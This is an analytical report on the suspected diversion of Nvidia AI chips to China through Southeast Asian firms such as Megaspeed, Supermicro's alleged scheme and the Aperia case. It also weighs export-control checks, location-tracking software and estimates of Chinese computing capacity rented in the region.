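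The most plausible innocent explanation for a large gap in mid-2025 is that much of the hardware was in storage and some of the rest arrived late. Nvidia's later claim to have identified nearly everything supports this explanation, but Nvidia sold the chips. The direct evidence of diversion covers only a handful of machines. Epoch's range, from none to all of the 50,000, is therefore reasonable, although the upper limit may be too low for Blackwells.

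### Is Megaspeed a Chinese company?

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. The US government's blacklisting rule lists "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore company and its Thai affiliate. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and run entirely from outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS examined the corporate records and concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. A spin-off can change owners, so Megaspeed's origin alone does not show who its parent company is today.

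Megaspeed had an office in Singapore, but its executives were mostly based in China, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office that summarises the *New York Times* investigation. The letter says the company's chief executive, James Tan, was a Singaporean living in Shanghai. Only two employees were in the Singapore office when reporters visited, according to the newspaper's *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. A cloud company can operate with a small office because its equipment is elsewhere, but the location of Megaspeed's executives makes it harder to accept that the company was run entirely from outside China.

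The financing evidence comes mainly from company filings that Culper found. Culper chose which filings to publish and benefits from an alarming interpretation, but other people can check the filings, which they can't do with its unnamed sources.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed received $2.9 billion of refundable deposits in 2024 | Its financial statements, read by Culper |
| Speedmatrix pledged its whole business to Apex Enterprise Solutions in June 2024 | A Malaysian company filing, read by Culper |
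| Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba | A Singapore company filing, read by Culper, and news reporting |
| Alibaba rents chips from Megaspeed | News reporting by Bloomberg |
| The $2.9 billion came from Alibaba | Culper's inference from the filings |
| Alice Huang, the founder, still runs Megaspeed | One unnamed employee who spoke to Culper; Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 |

Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Almost all of the increase came from deposits made by a party not named in the accounts. Megaspeed passed on about the same amount to subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix.

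Apex's accounts contain matching figures. As of 31 March 2025, it had borrowed $4.2 billion from Alibaba and paid $4.1 billion in advance for goods or services. Its only stated purpose was procurement. If Apex was the depositor, Megaspeed received about 71% of those advance payments. The filings document Alibaba's loans to Apex, Megaspeed's payments to its subsidiaries and Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex, but not a transfer from Apex to Megaspeed. The pledge makes such a transfer likely, because a company rarely offers its entire business as security to someone who is not funding it.

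Culper calls this secret financing through apparent shell companies. It could also be a tenant paying in advance for computing capacity and asking for security in case the supplier failed. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad at the time, and Thairath, a Thai news outlet, notes that Nvidia saw these rentals as a way to maintain American leadership in AI.

Nvidia's statement about shareholders can be accurate even if Alibaba paid for most of the hardware, because lenders and customers are not shareholders. But a company that finances the chips, holds a claim on them and uses them gets most of the benefits of owning them, without the licence that Alibaba would have needed to buy the same servers itself.

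Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted advanced chips covered by US export restrictions, and that it will use all legal avenues to protect its reputation. That reply addresses smuggling but does not explain the loans, the advance payments or the pledge. The financing evidence does not indicate where the missing chips are, since Alibaba could have paid for servers that are running lawfully in Johor.

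### What Nvidia knew, and when

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The statement does not include their findings. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

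Nvidia stresses that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily. The government had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that sales to a particular customer need a licence. Nvidia's partners, such as server makers, delivered the chips to Megaspeed, and they may have held stock when the block began. That could explain why another batch of Blackwells arrived five months later, in November 2025, so the customs record alone does not show that anyone broke the block.

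Nvidia's original vetting is harder to defend. It approved Megaspeed in four days in 2023, which is very little time to establish who owned a new company or how it would pay for billions of dollars of hardware. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. The board reinstated him on 23 November. The affair matters to vetting because Nvidia had to judge the compliance of a customer whose executive was close to its own chief executive. It probably doesn't explain the 2023 approval, because the earliest meeting between the two that Culper dates was in June 2024.

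Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for about 11 hours on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. By the end of the day he had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). That concession is compatible with his statement about Megaspeed because it was about Nvidia's chips in general.

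Huang's answers about Megaspeed added little. The committee's Republican majority reported that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, how much revenue it earned from them, what checks it had made or why it stopped selling. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) contrasts these replies with his confident past denials of smuggling. Huang might have been expected to know more, since Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in the region and Nvidia had told US officials what its inspectors found there, though a chief executive may not remember one customer's orders.

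On 3 December Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties asked about Megaspeed. The chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott had already told the Commerce Department to keep its files and asked for every "is informed" letter it had issued since January 2025. Sales records and inspection reports would settle most of the questions that Huang could not answer.

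### A blacklisting without a finding

On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The six include Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Thai affiliate and Apex, but not Novagate. Each company now needs a licence to receive anything covered by US export regulations and can expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not conclude that any had occurred.

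The scope of the listing is disputed. Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's chips, and BIS often attaches a footnote to such listings to make clear that they cover foreign-made goods containing US technology, but it left the footnote out this time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing can stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS rejected his reading, and a Commerce official said that other regulations already give the US authority over advanced chips wherever they are made.

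If BIS is right, the missing footnote makes no difference to the chips at issue, although it could matter for less advanced foreign-made equipment. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly affects server makers and distributors that still had chips to sell. It does not help locate the chips that Megaspeed already had.

Inquiries in Asia have not settled the matter either. Singapore police detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but later released her. She is now in China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that the investigation was continuing and that his government was in talks with the American authorities. The government of Malaysia, where most of the hardware went, said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations and would welcome credible information.

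Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate those reports. Their review could resolve the inventory question if they matched the serial number of every imported server to a machine that an independent inspector had seen, and if Megaspeed published the result.

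## Why do sellers lose sight of the end user?

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Sellers often have less information than an inspection provides, and rely on forms, company records and serial numbers, which describe the buyer at the time of the sale.

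At the same hearing, Huang accepted that smugglers carry computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He blamed the many tiers of the global supply chain (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). The number of tiers explains only part of the problem, because in the main prosecutions in the United States and Singapore, server makers allegedly received false information about their own direct customers.

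### What the law expects a seller to know

Many US export rules depend on what a seller knows about the end user, the end use and the final destination. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the seller's duty in a letter to Nvidia dated 1 June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Under BIS's "know your customer" guidance, a seller that notices abnormal circumstances, or "red flags", may have to investigate them. If it finds no good explanation and ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known about the violation, and deliberately ignoring bad news can increase the penalty.

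When a new company with no website orders 500 servers for delivery to a freight forwarder, the server maker has to ask questions. If the company then produces convincing leases and customer contracts, the server maker has probably done its duty, even if the contracts are forgeries and the servers go to China.

A clean compliance record is therefore weak evidence that chips stayed where they should, because a company that doesn't look hard for diversion may not find any. Warren asked Nvidia's audit committee what records it had seen to support company officers' claims that they had found no diversion, and whether outside auditors had ever reviewed the compliance programme.

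Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, researches customers and looks for red flags. Huang says Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them, but this covers only Nvidia's beliefs about its own customers. If "customer" means the server maker that buys the chips, his statement could be true even if a distributor two sales later sent all of them to China.

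### What each check can miss

| Check | What the seller learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| End-user statement | The user and location that the buyer names | Lies, and later resale |
| Customer check | Registration, directors, owners, blacklist matches | Hidden backers, owners below a legal threshold |
| Serial number | Which machine went to which customer | Where the machine is now |
| Warranty claim | Who wants a repair, and often where | Machines whose owners never ask for one |
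| Site visit | What was on show that day | Replicas, and removal after the visit |
| Location software | Roughly where a reporting chip is | Chips that do not report, and who is using them |

An end-user statement can be accurate when the buyer signs it and wrong a year later. A Malaysian cloud company that loses its main tenant might sell its servers to a dealer, who might send them to Shenzhen. The server maker's records would still list the cloud company as the end user.

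Serial numbers help investigators trace a machine once it has been found. Nvidia can match a chip to the server maker that bought it, and the server maker can match the finished server to its own customer. To trace it further, investigators need that customer's records. The public trail of the Blackwell rack in Shanghai stopped there because Gigabyte has not named its Malaysian customer. Since tracing only works on machines that turn up, it can't show how many others have gone missing.

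Warranty claims have a similar bias. The owner of a smuggled server has a good reason not to ask for a repair, because doing so would reveal where the server is. An unusually low number of claims from one customer could be a warning sign, though new machines also produce few claims.

Sellers lose the most information at resale. A distributor has a commercial reason to keep its customers' names from the server maker, which might otherwise sell to them directly. Unless a contract or a regulator requires the distributor to report its sales, the server maker's records end with the distributor.

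Nvidia now wants customer lists from "neoclouds", specialised cloud companies that rent out its chips, before it allocates any hardware to them. The lists must include the capacity each customer needs, according to reporting by The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre is late, which should leave fewer chips sitting in warehouses. It has not published these requirements and declined to comment on them.

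A cloud company's customer list could give Nvidia the names of tenants, which sales records and serial numbers do not contain. But the cloud company writes the list itself, a tenant on it may be a reseller, and the tenants may change within months. Nvidia can insist on the lists because demand for its chips exceeds supply. It would have less power to insist if its customers could easily buy elsewhere.

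### $2.5 billion of servers for one company

The alleged Supermicro scheme needed only a short supply chain. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The account that follows comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which calls Supermicro "the U.S. Manufacturer" and the buyer "Company-1".

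Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The defendants allegedly told executives at Company-1, a firm in Southeast Asia, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which sent them on to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved inside Supermicro.

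Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of that amount, reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

If the allegations are true, two senior people at Supermicro knew where the servers were going while its compliance team had a false name on file. A compliance team gets much of its information about a customer from sales staff, so it can't easily catch a false end user whom those staff have vouched for.

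Site visits allegedly failed as well. In August 2025 Supermicro audited the servers Company-1 was supposed to be storing. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a later inspection by the US Commerce Department.

An inspector who counted boxes and read labels could have found the expected number of servers. Checking serial numbers chosen at random from the shipping list would not have helped if the replicas carried matching labels. The inspector would also have to check that a machine works, for example by switching it on to verify its chips' identities, which is hard to do in a warehouse without enough power and cooling. Stored hardware therefore remains unverified until someone tests it, including the Megaspeed chips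 that Nvidia inspected in warehouses.

### What is charged and what is proved

| Point | Position |
|---|---|
| Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers | Alleged; Supermicro's sales records could confirm it |
| At least $510 million of servers reached China in spring 2025 | Alleged |
| The other $2.0 billion or so | Prosecutors allege "massive quantities" went to China, but the Justice Department's summary gives no further dollar figure |
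| Liaw and Sun | Arrested in March 2026 and presumed innocent; Liaw has pleaded not guilty |
| Chang | A fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges |
| Supermicro | Not accused in the indictment |

Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw resigned from Supermicro's board the day after the announcement, and that the company put him and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun. Supermicro said it was cooperating with investigators.

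Each defendant is charged with conspiring to violate export control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The first count carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so a jury could convict on all three counts without deciding how many servers reached China or whether either dollar figure is correct.

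The number of chips is less certain than the dollar value, because the Justice Department did not give a count or name the models in its summary. At $200,000 for a server with eight H100s, $510 million would buy 2,550 servers, or 20,400 chips. If the shipments were racks like those in the Indosat deal, the same sum would buy only about 12,000 Blackwell chips, but these would have the computing power of 29,000 H100s.

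It is unclear from the summary which is closer. An FBI official is quoted as referring to "hundreds of servers", which fits racks better than eight-chip servers, since $510 million would buy 1,700 of the smaller machines even at $300,000 each, the price with B200s. But prosecutors also describe thousands of replicas, which fits the eight-chip servers better. The official may have been speaking loosely.

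### Singapore prosecutes the false statements

Singapore's police began investigating in 2025 after an anonymous tip about servers that had gone to Malaysia. Singapore prosecutors have charged people with lying to server makers, an offence they can prove without showing where the servers ended up.

Between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore cloud business, allegedly made false claims to Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers the executives were buying (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Prosecutors charged two of the executives in February 2025 and the third, Aperia's finance chief, in April 2026. In July 2026 they added charges against three Aperia companies and a fourth firm, Luxuriate Your Life.

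The man who controlled Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee of the company and that it would keep the servers and lease them out. A leasing business would explain why a little-known firm needed so many servers. Supermicro would have had to check the firm's finances, premises and prospective customers to test the claim.

The November 2026 charges concern what happened to the servers after Aperia obtained them. Shi Bingzhe was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police allege the two firms acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

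According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), the 41 charges against Shi allege that he consented to money-laundering offences by his two companies. Prosecutors do not accuse him of lying to a server maker. The alleged proceeds of crime are the servers, which police believe Aperia obtained by fraud. Police also believe Shi had reasonable grounds to suspect this. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000 (about $390,000), or both, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Singapore has now charged five people and six companies.

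Prosecutors do not have to prove that any of the 917 servers reached China, although some news reports call them smuggled. Police have traced servers in the wider case only as far as Malaysia, and the authorities say they "most likely" contain goods under US export controls. The figure of 917 is better evidence of resale than of smuggling. If the allegations are right, the server makers had Aperia on file as the end user while it was selling machines on in batches that averaged 22.

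The 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips at eight chips each. Epoch AI already counts 10,000 chips for Aperia in its list of known cases, and the two figures probably cover many of the same machines, so adding them together would inflate the total.

The evidence is also spread across several countries. Singapore's investigators could examine Aperia's records at home, but they had to seek information about Supermicro, an American company. Confirming the final destination would take records from Malaysia and perhaps China.

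### Aivres and its blacklisted shareholder

A seller can know who its customer is and still find the customer hard to classify. For example, Aivres, the California company that sold 32 racks to Indosat, is not on the US Entity List. But Inspur Group, a Chinese company that is on the list, owns about a third of Aivres through Aivres's parent company.

A supplier that searched the Entity List for Aivres would find no match. If it checked the company's ownership, it would find that Inspur, which is on the list, holds a large minority stake. That is a reason to ask more questions, but it is not a ban. Inspur's stake alone would not bring Aivres under a rule that extended the list to any company at least half owned by a listed one. A 25% threshold would cover Aivres, but it would also cover companies whose listed shareholders have little say in how they operate.

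The size of a stake is an imperfect guide to control. A shareholder with a third of the votes can dominate a company if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but may have little influence if a single investor holds the other two-thirds. A supplier needs the full list of shareholders, and sometimes the agreements between them, to tell which is the case.

A chip that Aivres receives in California is still in the United States, so export licensing normally becomes relevant only when the finished rack goes abroad. Checks on Aivres's ownership would have revealed nothing about Indosat's Chinese tenant.

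Counting everything Aivres buys as Chinese demand could overstate that demand, since Aivres can also sell to customers with no link to China.

### Malaysia has permits but wants a list of buyers

Malaysia has tried to improve its records by requiring permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. These permits could identify hardware that ordinary customs codes group with other computers. If Malaysia published the permit records, researchers could compare them with China's import figures. If the permits covered only a small amount of trade while China recorded billions of dollars of imports, openly declared AI exports would be unlikely to explain the mirror gap.

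The permit system records only exports that people declare correctly. A smuggler who describes AI servers as "computer components", as in the load officers seized in June 2026, has no reason to apply for a permit.

The permits also apply when chips leave Malaysia, but the government knows less about who imports them. On 1 December 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told parliament that he could not enforce the US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He has asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

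His complaint needs some interpretation, because Bloomberg and Culper both found importers named in trade records, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The government probably has many of the names but cannot tell which shipments contained controlled chips or which data centre received them. An importer may also be a logistics company that never uses the hardware.

A US list would have gaps too. If Washington compiled it from exporters' filings, it would contain the names that buyers gave their suppliers. For the alleged Supermicro scheme, it would have shown Company-1 as the end user. The list would still be useful if Malaysian officials compared it with actual sites, because they could identify places worth a visit, such as an importer with no data centre or a data centre with far fewer chips than its owner had imported.

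Malaysia could start this comparison with its 117 approved data-centre projects. It has ordered their operators not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed or the other blacklisted companies. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), Johari had said on 18 November that Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports and would notify the projects of the new US requirements once Washington officially communicated them. The US rule on remote access took effect the next day.

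This cooperation has political limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that Malaysia will enforce export laws but will not accept US conditions that bar Chinese companies from investing there. Malaysian officials are therefore more likely to act on evidence of illegal re-export than on Chinese ownership alone.

### Too few inspectors for too many sites

The United States has little capacity to check for itself. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. If that officer did nothing but visit Malaysia's 117 approved projects, at two a week, visiting them all would take more than a year, and chips might also be in warehouses that aren't part of those projects.

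Inspectors could learn more from the same number of visits by choosing some sites at random. Suppose that 12 of the 117 projects had missing hardware. If inspectors visited 20 of the 117 at random, they would have about a 91% chance of visiting at least one of the 12, assuming that they could recognise the problem. The share of random visits that found missing hardware would also give a rough estimate of how common the problem is. Visits based on tips usually find more violations, but they can't provide that estimate because the sites were already suspicious.

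### How a location check works

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

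The software locates chips using data from the servers and the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a computer at a known address in Johor sends a message to a chip and receives the reply four milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Johor, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

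A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a message. The method is better at ruling out distant places than at pinpointing a chip. Location software also needs a secure way to identify the hardware, to confirm that the reply comes from the right chip. Nvidia advertises a cryptographic check of the chips as part of Fleet Intelligence.

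The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but may not be enough to distinguish Johor from neighbouring Singapore, or one data centre in Johor from another.

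Coverage is a bigger limitation for measuring the flow. Fleet Intelligence monitors just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Customers who adopted the software voluntarily were probably among the least likely to smuggle. The new requirement should reduce that bias, but Nvidia has not given a start date, and it covers neoclouds rather than every distributor or warehouse.

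Once most chips in a region report their location, researchers can learn something from the ones that stop. A chip that stops reporting may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected from the network. Researchers would need to know how often chips stop reporting for ordinary reasons before treating an increase as evidence of smuggling.

### Would the Chip Security Act fill the gap?

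The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require checks of this kind. The Commerce Department would have to make companies either track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill.

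The draft law allows for facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the signals as the toughest option. The choice will determine how much new data the law produces. Company statements could repeat the false names already in sellers' files, and inspectors would need to test machines to rule out replicas. Signals would provide independent evidence, but only from chips that are switched on and connected.

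The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence already runs on 100,000 chips, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when the owner cooperates. This deployment doesn't show whether tracking works when the owner tries to deceive it.

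In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Much of this argument does not apply to a program that only reports location, because it does not need the power to shut down a chip. Such a program still sends information out of a data centre, and some customers will want assurance about who can see it. Nvidia has released its software as open source, so customers can examine the code.

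Foster plans another bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would be closer to a kill switch, because a fault in the licensing system or an attack on it could stop lawful customers from using their chips.

Resellers worry more about delay. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face more compliance requirements. He fears the US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. The software is free, so for companies like his the main burden is likely to be staff time and late deliveries.

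Warren, who supports the bill, wants officials to be able to tell which country a chip has gone to. Location signals could show this for many chips, but not who is renting them. If a company in Hangzhou rents a chip in Johor, the software will correctly place the chip in Johor, but officials won't learn from it that the user is in Hangzhou.

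## How much do Chinese firms rent in Southeast Asia?

When a company in Hangzhou rents chips in Johor, the hardware never enters China, so it appears as an import in Malaysia's customs records but not in China's. The rent could appear in China's balance of payments, but only within a broad category of computer services, and it may not appear at all if the company's Singapore subsidiary pays it.

To estimate how much AI hardware Chinese firms rent in Southeast Asia, researchers look at who owns the region's data centres, who rents space in them and how much power they can supply. Two published estimates imply a total of roughly 360,000 to 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The uncertainty is wider than this range because few operators name their tenants or describe the hardware they run.

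### Why renting was lawful

US export rules apply when controlled goods, software or technology move. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network falls outside those rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A server maker had to follow the rules when it shipped a server to Malaysia. Once the server was there, its owner could generally let a Chinese company run work on it without a licence, even if the US government would have refused to let that company import the machine.

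The main exception was the headquarters test, which since November 2023 has restricted purchases of controlled chips based on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could rent a Malaysian company's servers but not buy its own. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the test stayed in force after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme that would have capped Malaysia's purchases. Some exporters had wondered whether the test had lapsed as well.

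Another exception depended on what the tenant used the chips for. In May 2025 BIS stated that supplying chips could require a licence if the supplier knew that someone would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military purposes. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS also advised exporters to look more closely at data centres with more than 10 megawatts (MW) of infrastructure for advanced chips, because such sites could give countries of concern enough chips to train AI models.

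The US government now takes a stricter view of whether some past rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Researchers who classify past rentals as lawful or unlawful therefore have to decide whether to accept the government's view.

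### 29 of 85 data centres

The best-known count comes from the *New York Times*, which analysed investment filings, trade records and industry data. It found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 (34%) of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand (reported in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*).

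The share of computing capacity could be very different from the share of sites. Suppose the 29 linked sites average 60 MW and the other 56 average 20 MW. The linked sites then have 61% of the capacity. If Chinese firms occupy only a third of the space in them, their share of total capacity drops to 20%.

The count overstates Chinese use where a part-Chinese owner leases its building to an American cloud company, or where a Chinese customer rents only one hall. It may also include sites with few AI chips, since ByteDance and Alibaba need ordinary servers for video and shopping. It understates Chinese use where the tenant rents through an intermediary or has never been named, which is why the *Times* wrote "at least". It also excludes smaller data centres.

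*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) measures capacity instead of buildings. It estimates that 32% of live capacity in the same four countries has known Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

The tenants of about 31% of the capacity are unknown. China-linked tenants rent 46% of the remaining 69%, and they would also rent 46% of the region's total if the unknown tenants resembled the known ones. The true share could be lower, because analysts look harder for Chinese tenants than for Japanese ones and so would have left fewer of them unidentified. It could also be higher, because Chinese tenants have more reason to stay hidden.

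Garcia Herrero puts the China-linked share above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand, so the combined share for Singapore and Indonesia must be below her regional figure of 32%. That figure is close to the 34% in the *Times* count, but in both, Chinese ownership qualifies as a link even when the tenants come from elsewhere, so they could share the same error.

Much of the region's construction has been in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore restricted new data centres from 2019, and developers found land and power more easily in Johor. Johor's growth is a poor measure of Chinese demand because American companies are expanding in Malaysia too. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants spending billions of dollars on huge data centres there.

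The way the region's data centres operate also hides who uses them. Companies built 16% of them for their own use, compared with 48% of live capacity in the United States. The other 84% are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. When the end user was Chinese, another company usually had to own the servers, so the landlord's tenant might be a cloud company such as Megaspeed rather than the Chinese user.

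### From megawatts to chips and dollars

Data-centre operators usually advertise capacity in megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts (1.3 per chip), and one with eight B200s draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts (1.8 per chip), so one megawatt can run about 770 H100s or 560 B200s.

At the server prices used earlier, one megawatt of hardware costs $19 million with H100s and $21 million with B200s, so its dollar value depends little on the chip model. Its computing capacity varies much more, from 770 H100e with H100s to 1,390 H100e with B200s.

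The table estimates how much of the power at a 100 MW data centre with a known Chinese tenant goes to AI servers that Chinese firms rent. The percentages are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share let to Chinese firms | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of that power in use | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of used power going to AI servers | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Power for rented AI servers | 10 MW | 37 MW | 86 MW |
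| Chips | 7,700 H100s | 24,000, with power split evenly between H100s and B200s | 47,500 B200s |
| H100e | 7,700 | 40,000 | 119,000 |
| Server value | $190 million | $740 million | $1.8 billion |

The high estimate of computing capacity is 15 times the low one for the same building and tenant. Differences in the three percentages account for a factor of 8.6, and the choice of chip model accounts for a further factor of 1.8.

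The share of a site let to Chinese firms is easiest to establish when one company takes a whole building. It can be harder to find out how full the site is, because "live" capacity means only that power is available, and a tenant may take a year or more to install all its servers. Estimates of how much of its capacity goes to AI chips are often guesses. Liquid cooling suggests that a building was designed for AI chips, but it doesn't show how many have arrived.

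Reported megawatts can overstate how many chips a site holds. A developer may announce a 500 MW campus when only the first 50 MW is running. Some figures also cover the whole site, including cooling, which might take a quarter of the power in a tropical climate. Treating such a figure as server power would overestimate the number of chips by a third.

### Checking the regional total

National estimates of Chinese computing capacity offer a check on the building-by-building method. ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 imply that Chinese firms rented about 1 million H100e abroad, or 35% of all Chinese capacity. Garcia Herrero reports that the Institute for Progress puts the share at 23% for 2026 and expects it could reach 32% in 2027. If capacity inside China were still 1.8 million H100e, as ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, a 23% share would mean about 540,000 H100e rented abroad.

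Garcia Herrero adds that Southeast Asia accounts for two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand. Applying that share gives the range for the region:

| | Institute for Progress share | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 540,000 H100e | 990,000 H100e |
| Of which Southeast Asia | 360,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
| Power for the servers | 330 MW | 610 MW |
| Server value | $7 billion | $12 billion |

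The last two rows assume the middle column's mix of chips. ChinaTalk's range for overseas rental would imply between 400,000 and 1.2 million H100e in Southeast Asia.

The lower estimate looks cautious. If half of Megaspeed's recorded imports were Blackwells and all its chips stayed in the region, the company alone would account for about 240,000 H100e, or two-thirds of the 360,000.

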